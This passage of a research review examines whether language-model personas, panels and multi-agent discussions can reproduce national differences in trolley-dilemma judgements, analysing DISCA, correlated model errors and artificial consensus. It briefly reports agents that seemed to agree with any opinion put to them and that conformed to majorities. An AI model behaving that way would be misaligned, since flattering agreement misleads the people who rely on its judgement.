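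Records of real individuals preserve those proportions and the way traits occur together. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) described 64,000 people from 64 countries by their circumstances, attitudes and psychological traits, and compared four models' predictions with the well-being those people reported. *AI as Respondent* (Peng, Aassve and Cavalli) used the profiles of real participants in China and the United States to simulate judgements of family life. Its descriptions of families vary several features at once, much as the Moral Machine varies its characters.

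An interview could give the model even more detail about a person, because it records her own words instead of relying on what others say about people like her. It might reveal that she thinks it is wrong for anyone to choose who dies, which no combination of age, income and religion would show. The case for including such detail is strong in principle, because demographic traits explain little about people's choices in the Moral Machine.

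None of these four studies of richer personas used trolley dilemmas. The trolley experiments described so far used only a nationality, a single trait or a short list of demographics, so they don't show how well a fuller description would work. A researcher could test this with the Moral Machine's records by describing a visitor with some of the choices from one session and having a model predict the rest. The model would have to predict better than a simple statistical method using the same choices, since otherwise the human data alone would explain its accuracy.

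## Building a country from a panel of simulated respondents

A single persona gives only one view of a country, and models tend to exaggerate that view. Averaging the responses of a panel partly cancels errors that point in different directions, but it does not remove a stereotype that all the respondents share.

DISCA (Disagreement-Informed Steering for Cultural Alignment), a method by Dao-Sy and colleagues, builds such panels for the MultiTP dilemmas in 20 countries. It needs only a survey of each country's values and the model's logits, so it does not work with models whose developers keep the logits private. It uses no human answers to trolley dilemmas and leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

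### Four personas from survey averages

DISCA takes its personas from the World Values Survey, using the ten variables that Greco and colleagues chose. For each country, it averages the answers of people under 36, people aged 36 to 55, people over 55, and all respondents together. It rescales each average to a number from 0 to 1 and turns it into one of four phrases. On religiosity, for example, a score between 0.50 and 0.75 becomes "moderately religious". The persona prompt is a paragraph made of the ten phrases, in the country's language.

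Because they are built from these averages, the four personas differ little. The American ones share eight of their ten descriptions and differ only in age, national pride and views on contested moral acts. All four personas picked the same side in 91% of dilemmas with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and in 89% with the 14-billion-parameter one. In a country where 75% of people spare the young, four people drawn at random would all agree in only about 32% of age dilemmas (0.75⁴ + 0.25⁴). A panel of group averages therefore cannot represent the disagreement among individuals.

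Dao-Sy and colleagues checked the panels with cultural consensus theory, which tests whether a group's answers reflect one shared view. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, apply the theory to language models to distinguish human diversity from artificial uniformity. The test divides the amount of agreement explained by the strongest common pattern by the amount explained by the second strongest. A ratio above 3 counts as a single shared view, and the median panel reached 22 or 23, depending on the model. This result rules out a panel of four unrelated caricatures of a country, but the test can't rule out four near-copies of the same caricature.

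### From five gaps to one answer

For each dilemma, the model answers one prompt without a persona and one with each of the four personas. DISCA runs all five prompts in both option orders and combines the two results for each, which gives five gaps between the logits of the two options.

Suppose the choice is between a boy and an elderly man. Without a persona, the gap in the boy's favour is 1.2. The personas give gaps of 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, with a mean of 0.6. At a temperature of 1, replacing the base gap with this mean lowers the probability of sparing the boy from about 0.77 to 0.65. This improves the estimate only if the country's true rate is closer to 0.65 than to 0.77.

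DISCA then makes a small refinement to the mean. It draws 64 random adjustments and scores each by how much closer it brings the answer to every persona's gap, compared with the base gap. Moving away from a persona counts 2.25 times as much as moving towards one, to discourage compromises that one age group strongly rejects. The refinement is an average of the 64 adjustments that gives more weight to those with higher scores.

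The method runs this search twice with fresh random draws. If the two runs give refinements d₁ and d₂, it multiplies their average by

r = exp[−(d₁ − d₂)² / 0.04]

When the runs agree, r is 1 and the refinement is kept in full. r falls to 0.37 when they differ by 0.2 and to 0.02 when they differ by 0.4.

DISCA blends the panel mean with the base gap, then adds what remains of the refinement. The panel mean typically received a weight of 0.65 to 0.71 in the two Qwen2.5 models. With a weight of 0.7, the blend in the example is 0.78, and the probability of sparing the boy is 0.69.

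The last step brings in a running average of the scores from the country's earlier dilemmas:

final score = a × running average + (1 − a) × this dilemma's score

The weight a is 0 for the first 50 dilemmas, then rises to about 0.92 by the last of the 310. It averages about 0.54 over all 310. The running average mixes all six attributes, so a late dilemma about age gets most of its score from earlier dilemmas, including those about pets, gender and status. A system that answered one question at a time, or questions about many countries in turn, would have no such average.

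### Why disagreement should weaken the correction

The theory behind DISCA concerns how much of a panel's correction to apply. Let Δ be the correction that the panel suggests, which is its mean minus the base gap, or −0.6 in the example. Let Δₕ be the correction that would reproduce the country's real judgement. Assume that each persona's gap is the true value plus an independent error, and that these errors average zero and have variance τ². The mean of N personas then has an error variance of τ²/N. If a method applies only a fraction γ of the correction, its expected squared error is

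Error(γ) = γ²τ²/N + (1 − γ)²Δₕ²

The first term is the noise that the correction brings in, and the second is the part of the true correction that the method leaves out. The error is smallest when

γ* = Δₕ² / (Δₕ² + τ²/N)

If the personas agree perfectly, the method should apply the whole correction. The more they disagree, the less of it the method should apply.

In the example, the four gaps have a variance of about 0.047. If the true correction were −0.6, the best fraction would be 97%. Personas with gaps of −0.9, 0.1, 1.1 and 2.1 would have the same mean but a variance of 1.67. The best fraction would then be 46%, and the probability of sparing the boy would fall to 0.72 instead of 0.65.

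Δₕ is unknown, so DISCA cannot calculate γ* and uses r as a rough substitute. Like γ*, r shrinks as disagreement grows, but it applies only to the refinement and not to the panel's whole correction.

The assumption of independent errors is a more serious problem. All four personas run on the same model, so they may share errors, which would not show up as disagreement. If each persona overstated a country's respect for the elderly by the same amount, the panel would look reliable and the formula would give the mistaken correction full weight. Dao-Sy and colleagues acknowledge that such a panel can steer a model confidently in the wrong direction.

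In their later analysis, the correlation between a panel's disagreement and the unmodified model's error across countries and attributes was only 0.06 for one Qwen2.5 model and 0.02 for the other. This does not support a claim in an earlier version of their paper that the unmodified model is already well calibrated for a country when that country's personas agree.

### Results for seven models

The table gives the average misalignment score over the 20 countries. For the two middle columns, Dao-Sy and colleagues recalculated the scores with parts of the method switched off. The last column gives the average correlation between the full method's six sparing rates and people's.

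| Model | Unmodified | Panel mean only | Panel mean and running average | Full DISCA | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.849 | 0.794 | 0.643 | 0.668 | −0.01 |
| Magistral 24B | 0.403 | 0.330 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.62 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.454 | 0.378 | 0.344 | 0.346 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.575 | 0.564 | 0.465 | 0.466 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.453 | 0.373 | 0.338 | 0.362 | 0.45 |
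| Phi-3.5-mini 3.8B | 0.638 | 0.649 | 0.562 | 0.571 | −0.35 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.495 | 0.508 | 0.480 | 0.478 | 0.46 |

DISCA lowered misalignment by 10 to 24% on six models and by 3% on Gemma. Even without DISCA, Phi-4 scored far better than a Llama model five times its size, so the paper's highlighted result, that Phi-4 with DISCA scores better than the unmodified Llama, is little evidence about the method.

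The absolute scores are less impressive than the reductions. Llama and Phi-3.5-mini still do worse than a coin flip, which scores 0.48, and Qwen3-VL and Gemma are close to that level. The best three models score about 0.35, roughly twice the score the global-average baseline would get even for a country at the edge of every human range.

The correlations of Llama and Phi-3.5-mini with people's preferences remained at or below zero, mainly because both models spare the larger group much too rarely. DISCA reduced Llama's error on this attribute only from 59 to 45 percentage points. If Llama spared the larger group as often as people do, its average correlation would be 0.40. With the same correction, Phi-3.5-mini's would be only 0.10, because it also has other preferences in the wrong order.

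Some large failures don't show up in the averages. Phi-4's score for the United States improved from 0.497 to 0.243, but its score for Iran worsened from 0.397 to 0.530. Magistral and Qwen2.5 7B matched Germans' judgements fairly well without DISCA, and adding it made both worse.

### What produced the gain

The elaborate parts of DISCA contribute little. Removing the refinement improved the average score of all seven models, by 0.001 to 0.004. In the two Qwen2.5 models, the refinement was typically 0.5 to 1% as large as the panel's mean gap, and r was typically above 0.98. The check for agreement between two runs could therefore change very little.

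Simple averaging with the same running average did better than full DISCA on five models, matched it on Magistral and did slightly worse on Gemma. Blending with the base gap may still offer some protection against bad panels. Across 40 combinations of country and Qwen2.5 model, the largest increase in misalignment was 0.065 with full DISCA and 0.087 with simple averaging.

The running average matters much more. DISCA lowers Llama's score from 0.849 to 0.668 with the average, but only to 0.830 without it. However, including the average worsens Magistral's score from 0.302 to 0.350. Because the average mixes the six attributes, it pulls their sparing rates towards a common value. Such flat rates can score well, as did the invented rule that picked the majority side 68% of the time in every kind of dilemma.

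How the survey information reaches the model also matters. Dao-Sy and colleagues put each country's national profile into a one-paragraph prompt and gave it to Phi-4. The score hardly changed, from 0.454 to 0.453 (lower is better). A panel of six demographic personas without any survey data did much better with long descriptions, scoring 0.364, but scored 0.460 with one-sentence descriptions. On this model, DISCA beats the panel with long descriptions by about 0.02, a much smaller margin than over the unmodified model.

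### Knowledge of the country or moderation

Some of DISCA's gain may be unrelated to the country, because the misalignment score rewards moderate answers. Dividing every gap by 8, a number chosen using the human data, beat DISCA on four models and produced at least two-thirds of its gain on the other three.

A comparison method tested on Phi-4 required no human data. Randomly switching off a tenth of the network's internal signals and averaging eight answers lowered the model's score from 0.454 to 0.403. Added noise alone therefore produced almost half as much improvement as DISCA.

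DISCA moderates the gaps before combining them, dividing them by 4 for species, 3.5 for gender and 1.5 for the other attributes. The paper does not list this step for the unmodified models. The division may explain why the prompt without a persona scored better when run alongside the panel than in the separate unmodified run (0.403 instead of 0.468 for Qwen2.5 14B). Compared with the prompt run alongside the panel, DISCA improved that model's score by only 0.008 and did better in just 10 of the 20 countries.

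Dao-Sy and colleagues replaced each country's survey profile with another country's, chosen either at random or as the most different one available. This gives a more direct estimate of how much the country matters.

| Profile | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| correct country | 0.356 | 0.395 |
| random other country | 0.357 | 0.412 |
| most different country | 0.359 | 0.416 |

With the 7-billion-parameter model, using the wrong profile reduced the gain over the separate unmodified run by 0.001 to 0.003, or about 1 to 3%. With the larger model, it reduced the gain by about 0.02, or roughly a quarter. The correct profile gave the better score in only 10 to 12 of the 20 countries. Only the comparison with the most different country on the larger model was clearly distinguishable from chance.

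Another check compared each country's simulated preferences with the human data of a randomly assigned country, over 1,000 reassignments. The mismatched data fitted at least as well as the correct data in about 75 to 100% of them. If the panels had captured what distinguishes countries, the correct match should have been among the best.

These tests may somewhat understate how much information the models hold about a country. The dilemmas stayed in the country's own language when the profile changed, so the language could still have supplied some local information. A wrong profile also describes real people, and may make a model's judgements more human in ways that all countries share. DISCA raised Phi-4's correlation with people's preferences from 0.08 to 0.56, and dividing all gaps by the same number would be unlikely to do that. Using different divisors for different attributes might explain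 part of the increase.

Evidence from these two models suggests that most of DISCA's gain does not depend on knowing the right country. The method makes the average strength of a model's preferences more realistic, but it has not been shown to reproduce differences between countries.

### Where the method carried over

The panel helped with some questions outside the Moral Machine. NormAd is a set of questions about whether a behaviour is socially acceptable in a given country. When the prompt supplied only the country, DISCA raised accuracy from 55.4% to 57.6% with Qwen2.5 7B and from 53.0% to 55.4% with the 14-billion-parameter model. Averaging the personas' probabilities gave almost the same results, 57.6% and 55.0%. When the prompt also stated the relevant value or rule, the unmodified model usually did best, presumably because the prompt already contained the information the personas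 would have supplied.

GlobalOpinionQA tests how closely a model's answers match the distribution of opinion in a country. Dao-Sy and colleagues used 560 of its questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys and measured the Jensen–Shannon distance, where lower is better. DISCA reduced the distance from 0.613 to 0.584 with the smaller Qwen2.5 model and from 0.669 to 0.611 with the larger one. Simple averaging reduced it further, to 0.569 and 0.588. In a separate test that reduced every question to two options, DISCA beat averaging by 0.319 to 0.359, but only DISCA used the running average.

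The method did not help on MENAValues, a set of survey questions from the Middle East and North Africa. Across 14 countries, the distance was 0.660 for the unmodified Qwen2.5 7B, 0.662 with DISCA and 0.642 with a prompt that named the country. Seven of the countries had no World Values Survey data, so their personas came from a regional average. DISCA also did worse than the prompt that named the country in the seven countries that had their own data, so missing data cannot explain the whole failure.

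### Forecasts and panels of individuals

Naming a country may work better when the prompt asks the model to predict how people there would answer than when it asks the model to play one of them. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared these prompts on 101 World Values Survey questions across 13 country-language combinations. They measured the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the model's answer and the distribution of people's answers.

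| Model | Role-play | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.291 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.309 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 0.283 |

Forecasting came closer to people's answers with three of the four models. With GPT-5.4 and Gemini, it helped more in all 13 combinations, although Gemini gave no usable answer to about a fifth of the forecasting questions. A forecast needs one prompt instead of a panel, so it is an obvious control for any more complicated method. However, each forecast in this experiment was a single answer, which cannot reproduce the spread of opinion within a country.

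A panel of simulated individuals might represent a country's views. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) drew real respondents from the World Values Survey and turned each person's answers about values into a persona. They averaged the personas' predicted answers to other questions from the same survey. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, across ten countries.

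These personas predicted national averages better than country labels or demographic personas did for most combinations of model and country. The gains were largest for countries that training data probably underrepresent, such as Ghana. Most of the benefit came from the first few personas, and adding nationality to their values helped only a little. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) tested two small open models in the United States and found no consistent overall gain from demographic personas. The two studies suggest that a persona's content matters more than the number of traits it lists.

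The value personas were tested on an easier task than simulating trolley judgements would be, because their traits and the test questions came from the same survey. A person's views on God and abortion predict how important religion is to her better than they predict whether she would push a man off a bridge.

Even this panel disagreed much less than people do. Abels and colleagues therefore widened the spread of the predicted answers without changing their average. If pₖ is the predicted probability of answer k, and rₖ is that answer's position on the scale, the corrected probability is

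qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(βrₖ)

A higher T spreads the answers out, and β shifts them back so that the average stays the same. With T chosen using human answers to the other questions, the corrected distributions came much closer to people's. This could help with trolley surveys that use rating scales, but not with two-option surveys like the Moral Machine, where the average determines the whole distribution. If a panel predicts that 90% of a country would spare the young when the true figure is 75%, only changing the average can restore the missing disagreement.

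## Whether simulated judgements converge, and what convergence shows

Simulated judgements can converge in several ways without getting any closer to the judgements people make. A panel's average becomes more stable as a researcher adds simulated respondents, different models can give the same answer, and agents that start out disagreeing can come to agree by discussing a case.

### More answers from one model

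Suppose half the people in a country would push the man in Footbridge, but a model playing people from that country pushes him 60% of the time. Its bias is 0.10, and single yes-or-no answers have a standard deviation σ of about 0.5. If a researcher averages n independent answers, the expected error (the root mean square) is:

Error = √(bias² + σ²/n)

| Answers | Random error | Total error |
|---|---|---|
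| 1 | 0.500 | 0.510 |
| 25 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.112 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.100 |

With 25 or more answers, the bias is at least as large as the random error. Increasing the number of answers from 100 to 10,000 lowers the total error by only about a tenth, and the total error never falls below 0.10, however many answers are collected.

The extra answers also make the wrong result look certain. With 10,000 answers, the margin of error is about one point, so the researcher would report that between 59% and 61% of people would push the man, when the true figure is 50%. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) warns against this overconfidence and proposes limiting the number of simulated answers based on how well the model's answers match people's.

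Current models have the same problem. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, asked 16 models to estimate how people had answered 961 survey questions. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, was on average as accurate as a poll of 23 randomly chosen people. A poll becomes more accurate as it includes more people, but rerunning a model largely repeats its error on a given question. Averaging two runs of the same model raised the equivalent poll size by only 1 to 3%. The questions came from opinion surveys, so the figure of 23 may not hold for trolley cases, but averaging runs would still not remove an error they share.

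### Agreement between different models

Averaging several models' judgements would help if the models erred in different directions. The usual argument for using a group is Condorcet's jury theorem. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the theorem assumes that there are two options, one of them correct, that voters are independent, and that they all have the same probability, above one half, of choosing correctly. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 84% of the time with five voters and about 98% with 25.

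Independence here means that, for a given question, one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. Language models do not meet this condition. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It offers three possible reasons: the models learned from much of the same public text, preference training may have given them similar habits, and they have similar architectures.

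Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much such correlations cost. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had said, so the task resembles predicting a human majority. The number of independent votes that k models are worth is

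k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.391, nine models are worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent models would have done this less than once. Their majority was right 72% of the time instead of the predicted 94%, and the best single model did just as well.

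Bang and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models. If the errors of their 16 models had been unrelated, combining the models would have been worth 207 respondents. In fact, it was worth 25, barely more than the best model alone. When that model missed by more than five percentage points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time, so a researcher who checked one against the other would usually not detect the error.

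Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the probability that a unanimous group is right as 1/(1 + (q/p)ᴷ), where K independent advisers are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q. Five independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time would be right in 98.6% of their unanimous verdicts. If they always copied each other, every verdict would be unanimous and only 70% would be right. Independent advisers should also disagree often. Among 20 who are each right 90% of the time, at least two dissent in 61% of cases, so a group that rarely splits on difficult questions may be repeating one opinion.

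The theorem is also hard to apply to trolley cases because they have no agreed correct answer. A researcher could count a country's majority view as correct, but even a majority vote that always matched that view would leave out everyone who disagrees.

Some agreement between models reflects only the question they were asked. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that models write strikingly similar texts and found that much of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Similarly, if 81% of people would divert the trolley, two people chosen at random will agree about 69% of the time (0.81² + 0.19²). Agreement between models is informative only when it exceeds agreement between people on the same cases.

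*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgements of models and people on 500 short moral cases in English. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with each other on 91% of verdicts, and human annotators agreed with each other on 88%. The gap was larger when models and people explained everyday moral verdicts by choosing from ten principles, such as harm and fairness. The overlap in their choices, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.69 between models, 0.42 between people and 0.35 between people and models. Only five people took part, three per case, so the human figures are rough. Still, the models appear to share a way of justifying verdicts that differs from people's.

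### Whether models reason their way to common values

Besides shared training, another possible explanation is that models converge because they reason well, as some people on online forums argue. On this view, a capable model that thinks about a case from first principles will recognise that the interests of everyone affected matter, whatever text it learned from. More capable models should then agree more.

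One way to test this is to invent a case on which no consensus exists, such as whether a company may enslave an alien species. But the models' training data includes a great deal about slavery, and preference training may have led them to condemn it. If they all condemned enslaving the aliens, that result would fit both explanations.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) inferred how strongly models prefer some outcomes to others, and found that these preferences became more alike as models grew. It suggests that the likely cause is overlapping training data. Larger models may learn the shared data more thoroughly, so their greater agreement doesn't settle what convergence shows either.

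Wrong answers help to separate the explanations. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of tests and 60% in another, about twice the baseline rate or more. More accurate models had more similar errors. Finding the truth can't explain this agreement, although some wrong answers may tempt any careful reader. Capable models therefore become more alike for reasons other than finding correct answers. Those reasons probably contribute to their moral agreement too, though reasoning may also play a part. A cleaner test would compare models trained on separate bodies of text, before any preference training, because that training can also narrow a model's answers.

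Even if the forum argument were right and better reasoning did lead models to common values, those might not be the values of the people a researcher wants to simulate. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that every major developer's more capable models were further from a human comparison group in their moral judgements than its less capable ones. The study describes its results as preliminary because it used few questions and a single human sample.

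### Agreement through discussion

Discussion lets agents correct each other, and it has sometimes improved models' answers to factual questions. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues tested whether it also brings models' moral judgements closer to people's. They gave 1,000 Moral Machine dilemmas to five models without personas: Grok 4 Fast, Qwen3 235B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and a DeepSeek chat model. Each model first voted privately. If the vote was split, all five saw the votes and reasons, then took turns defending or changing their positions for up to five rounds.

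The models agreed unanimously on 36.4% of the dilemmas before discussion and on 94.7% by the end of it, but the average difference between their AMCEs and people's rose from 0.209 to 0.315. Choosing at random would give about the same difference (roughly 0.32, estimated from the human values that the published figures imply).

The main reason is that discussion made moderate preferences nearly absolute. In the first votes, the models together spared humans over pets about 80% of the time, about as often as people do. After discussion, they did so about 98% of the time. Their rate of sparing the larger group rose from about 85% to 95%, which also moved it away from the human rate. However, discussion brought the models slightly closer to people on age and gender.

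Models that changed their votes mostly moved towards the majority. A model that started in the minority had about 27 times the odds of changing its vote, and each additional 100 words of argument was associated with about five times the odds. Qwen3's agreement with human judgements fell the most. Its average difference from them was the smallest at the start, at 0.111, but had risen to 0.320 by the end. It changed its vote in 34% of dilemmas, compared with 10% for Grok 4 Fast.

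Part of this effect may come from majority voting rather than discussion. If five independent voters each spare the young 70% of the time, a majority of them will spare the young 84% of the time, even without discussion. Todorov and colleagues compared the final decisions with all the first votes pooled. Comparing them with the majority of each group's first votes would show what the discussion added.

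Two of the nine preferences also look odd. The models favoured people crossing illegally over those crossing legally, and passengers over pedestrians, the reverse of what Ahmad and Takemoto found in most GPT-4o models. If this is a coding error, correcting it would reduce both averages by about 0.1, to roughly 0.10 and 0.21. The increase would stay the same, so the correction would not change the conclusion that discussion moved the models away from human preferences.

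In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) made each group from copies of the same model, which largely removes the effect of combining different opinions. They tested GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3 32B and QwQ on trolley problems and similar dilemmas. Each model rated how acceptable an act was from 1 to 7, first alone and then in pairs and groups of three. The groups talked for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgement, and then each agent rated the act privately.

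All six models were more accepting of direct harm for the greater good in groups than alone, although for GPT-4.1 the effect was clear only in groups of three. In dilemmas like Footbridge, where someone must harm a person directly, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as great after discussion, while ratings in dilemmas like Switch did not change significantly. A simulation that let its respondents talk to each other would therefore tend to shrink the gap between Switch and Footbridge, one of the most consistent findings in the human data.

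Human groups also become more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Keshmirian and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rokosz and colleagues that separated three possible causes: caring more about consequences, caring less about moral rules, and being less reluctant to act. In human groups, only concern for consequences increased.

The reasons for the shift varied by model. GPT-4.1 became more accepting only of acts that broke a moral rule but had the best consequences. Llama 3.3 also became more accepting of some acts with worse consequences, which greater concern for consequences cannot explain. On a separate questionnaire, five of the six models were more willing to use harm as a means when in groups. The average over all models looks more human, because the only significant increase was for acts that had the best consequences and respected the rules. The evidence that models shift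 for a different reason than humans do is therefore stronger for individual models than for models in general. The impartiality results are hard to interpret because the paper reports an overall increase, but its figures show a decrease for most of the models.

Neither experiment shows that models discuss moral questions as people do. Todorov and colleagues had no data on people who had discussed Moral Machine dilemmas, so they compared the models' group decisions with individual human choices. Even a perfect simulation of human discussion might not match those choices, because discussion changes people's judgements too. Keshmirian and colleagues could compare the direction of the shift with earlier human studies, but they did not run human groups alongside the models.

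### Artificial consensus

In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) uses the term "artificial consensus" for cases where agents choose the same option despite being assigned different values. Sela writes that this can happen because all the agents run on one model and share its tendencies, or because agents with minority views give way to the majority's arguments.

Agents can also converge because they lose track of what they disagreed about. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave each agent some of the facts of a case and a starting position, then tracked which facts remained through three rounds of discussion. The cases included 710 everyday dilemmas from Reddit on which people had not reached a consensus. By the last round, 54 to 65% of the important facts no longer appeared in any GPT-4.1 agent's message, depending on which agents could talk to each other.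 The loss was about 23% for Gemini 3 and 22% for Qwen 3.5. In discussions of news topics, the loss reached 72%.

The agents' positions became much more uniform than people's do in real online discussions, and their final positions stayed close to the underlying model's default. An agent may leave a fact out of its last message and still take it into account, so counting omitted facts probably overstates how much the agents had stopped considering. Trolley cases also contain few facts to omit. But if agents return to their model's default, a discussion can erase the cultural differences that their personas introduced.

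The rules of the discussion can also produce agreement. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) had three agents with different stakes in a dilemma debate it. A moderator wrote a proposal that addressed all their objections, and all three agents voted to accept it in 95% of cases in the main set. Agents can accept a compromise without agreeing about what is right, and a trolley case allows no compromise, because the bystander either pulls the lever or does not.

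Imitation can have the same effect without persuasive argument. *How do Role Models Shape Collective Morality?* (Liao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a tribe of seven GPT-4o agents, which learned each day what the others had done and updated numerical ratings of values such as sharing and robbery. When the tribe included a consistently generous elder whom the agents were told to look up to, their values moved towards his within about ten simulated days. Exploitation and robbery fell by about 65%. The setup strongly encouraged imitation, so the result shows how easily a respected figure can bring such agents' values together, but does not show how people would respond.

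Agents may also agree with one another simply because they tend to agree with any opinion put to them. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) had people discuss ethical questions with agents that represented care, duty-based ethics or pragmatism. Participants reported that the agents seemed to agree with every opinion, whatever their assigned outlook. They rated the human group members as better contributors and found no significant difference between the three kinds of agent.

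Using a different model for each viewpoint can reduce artificial consensus. Sela simulated 120 debates on child welfare and housing policy, in which seven agents with assigned priorities, such as security or simplicity, read the arguments and ranked three options. When he replaced a single model with seven different models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a measure of how concentrated first choices were on one option fell from 70.9% to 46.1% for child welfare and from 46.0% to 22.9% for housing.

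Such disagreement need not come from the assigned values. Three of the seven agents were assigned the same priority, security, but ran on different models, and they often behaved differently. Sela had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each agent's reasoning reflected its assigned priority. The two sides disagreed while reasoning from their assigned values in only about half of the expected conflicts between priorities.

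The same problem would affect a simulation of countries. If one model played Japan and another played Brazil, the two would probably disagree more than if a single model played both, but the extra disagreement might come from the models rather than the cultures. Swapping the models would help show which, because a cultural difference should stay with the country instead of moving with the model.

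### Agents from different simulated cultures

No published experiment seems to have had simulated people of different nationalities discuss trolley cases and compared them with human groups. The closest is *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024), which put GPT-3.5 agents with different national personas into groups of five to discuss questions about international relations from cross-national surveys. Each agent answered privately before and after the discussion, and the researchers excluded agents whose first answers did not fit their country's survey results.

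In the debates, agents who disagreed with the other four changed their private answer 46% of the time, and 88% of those who changed adopted the group's answer. Some of these changes were instability, since 15% of agents in groups that agreed from the start also gave a different answer later. But the difference between 15% and 46% suggests that being outnumbered had an effect.

Having an ally made little difference to whether agents changed their answers, and 44% of those in a minority of two did so. In the classic human experiments on conformity, a single ally removes most of the pressure to conform. The agent who spoke first also had a disproportionate influence on the group's answer, and sometimes changed its own view after learning only the other agents' nationalities. In collaborative discussions, agents claimed a nationality other than their own in about one message in 200.

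These results come from an old model and concern politics, and Baltaji and colleagues ran no human groups. Their design would still suit a trolley experiment. Researchers could simulate people from China and Vietnam, whose real counterparts differ widely on Footbridge, and ask privately for their judgements on the dilemma before and after a discussion. Human groups with the same mix of nationalities and starting opinions would follow the same procedure.

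If all the simulated participants ended up approving, they might have been persuaded by a good argument, followed the majority or drifted back to the model's default. Changing the starting majority would help to distinguish these explanations. If the groups always followed it, conformity would be the likely cause. If they approved regardless of the starting opinions, a default or a persuasive argument would be more likely. Showing the agents only each other's votes, without reasons, would then test whether the arguments mattered. Even if they did, human groups would have to be studied to find out whether real Chinese and Vietnamese participants would also come to agree.

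Some people see agreement after reflection not just as a prediction but as evidence that a judgement is right. *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium* (Duettmann, 2023) describes the method of reflection that philosophers often have in mind. A person compares her intuitions about cases with her general principles and revises both until they fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium. Someone who would divert the trolley but not push the man might find a principle that explains the difference, or decide that one of her reactions is a bias.

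If people from very different cultures separately reached the same judgement, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation, and so would local prejudice, because their prejudices differ. A better explanation would be that they had good reasons that all of them could recognise. But even among people, agreement might have a shared cause unrelated to moral truth. Duettmann discusses the suggestion that people refuse to push the man because of an aversion to direct violence that evolved in small groups, and then invent a principle to justify refusing.

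She is a pluralist who cautions against expecting universal moral agreement and thinks there may be as many reflective equilibria as there are people. If she is right, two people can reflect equally well and still disagree about Footbridge, so their disagreement does not show that either has made a mistake. She still favours debate between AI systems as a way to help people examine their own values.

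Both sides have reason to doubt a consensus among simulated cultures. The argument from agreement depends on people having reached their views from different starting points, but agents that run on one model share its training and biases, whatever nationality their prompts give them. A pluralist can object that real people might keep the views that some agents gave up, even after careful reflection. A simulation that reported only the final consensus would omit those people's views.

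## Training on human preferences compared with simulation

Since simulated respondents reproduce national differences so poorly, an obvious alternative is to train a model on people's actual judgements. A persona prompt affects only one conversation, whereas training can change the answers a model gives to every later user. How well this can work depends on the training objective. Preference training, the usual method, teaches a model which answers people favour, whereas simulation requires it to learn how many people give each answer.

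### From pairwise choices to a trained model

The standard form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides it into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good replies, which gives them a starting model that follows instructions.

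Next, the starting model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, called a rater, picks the better one. For example, the prompt might describe a car that will hit either a boy or an elderly man, with one answer sparing the boy and the other sparing the man. From many such choices, the developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a numerical score. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers an answer depends only on the gap between the two rewards:

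P(rater prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

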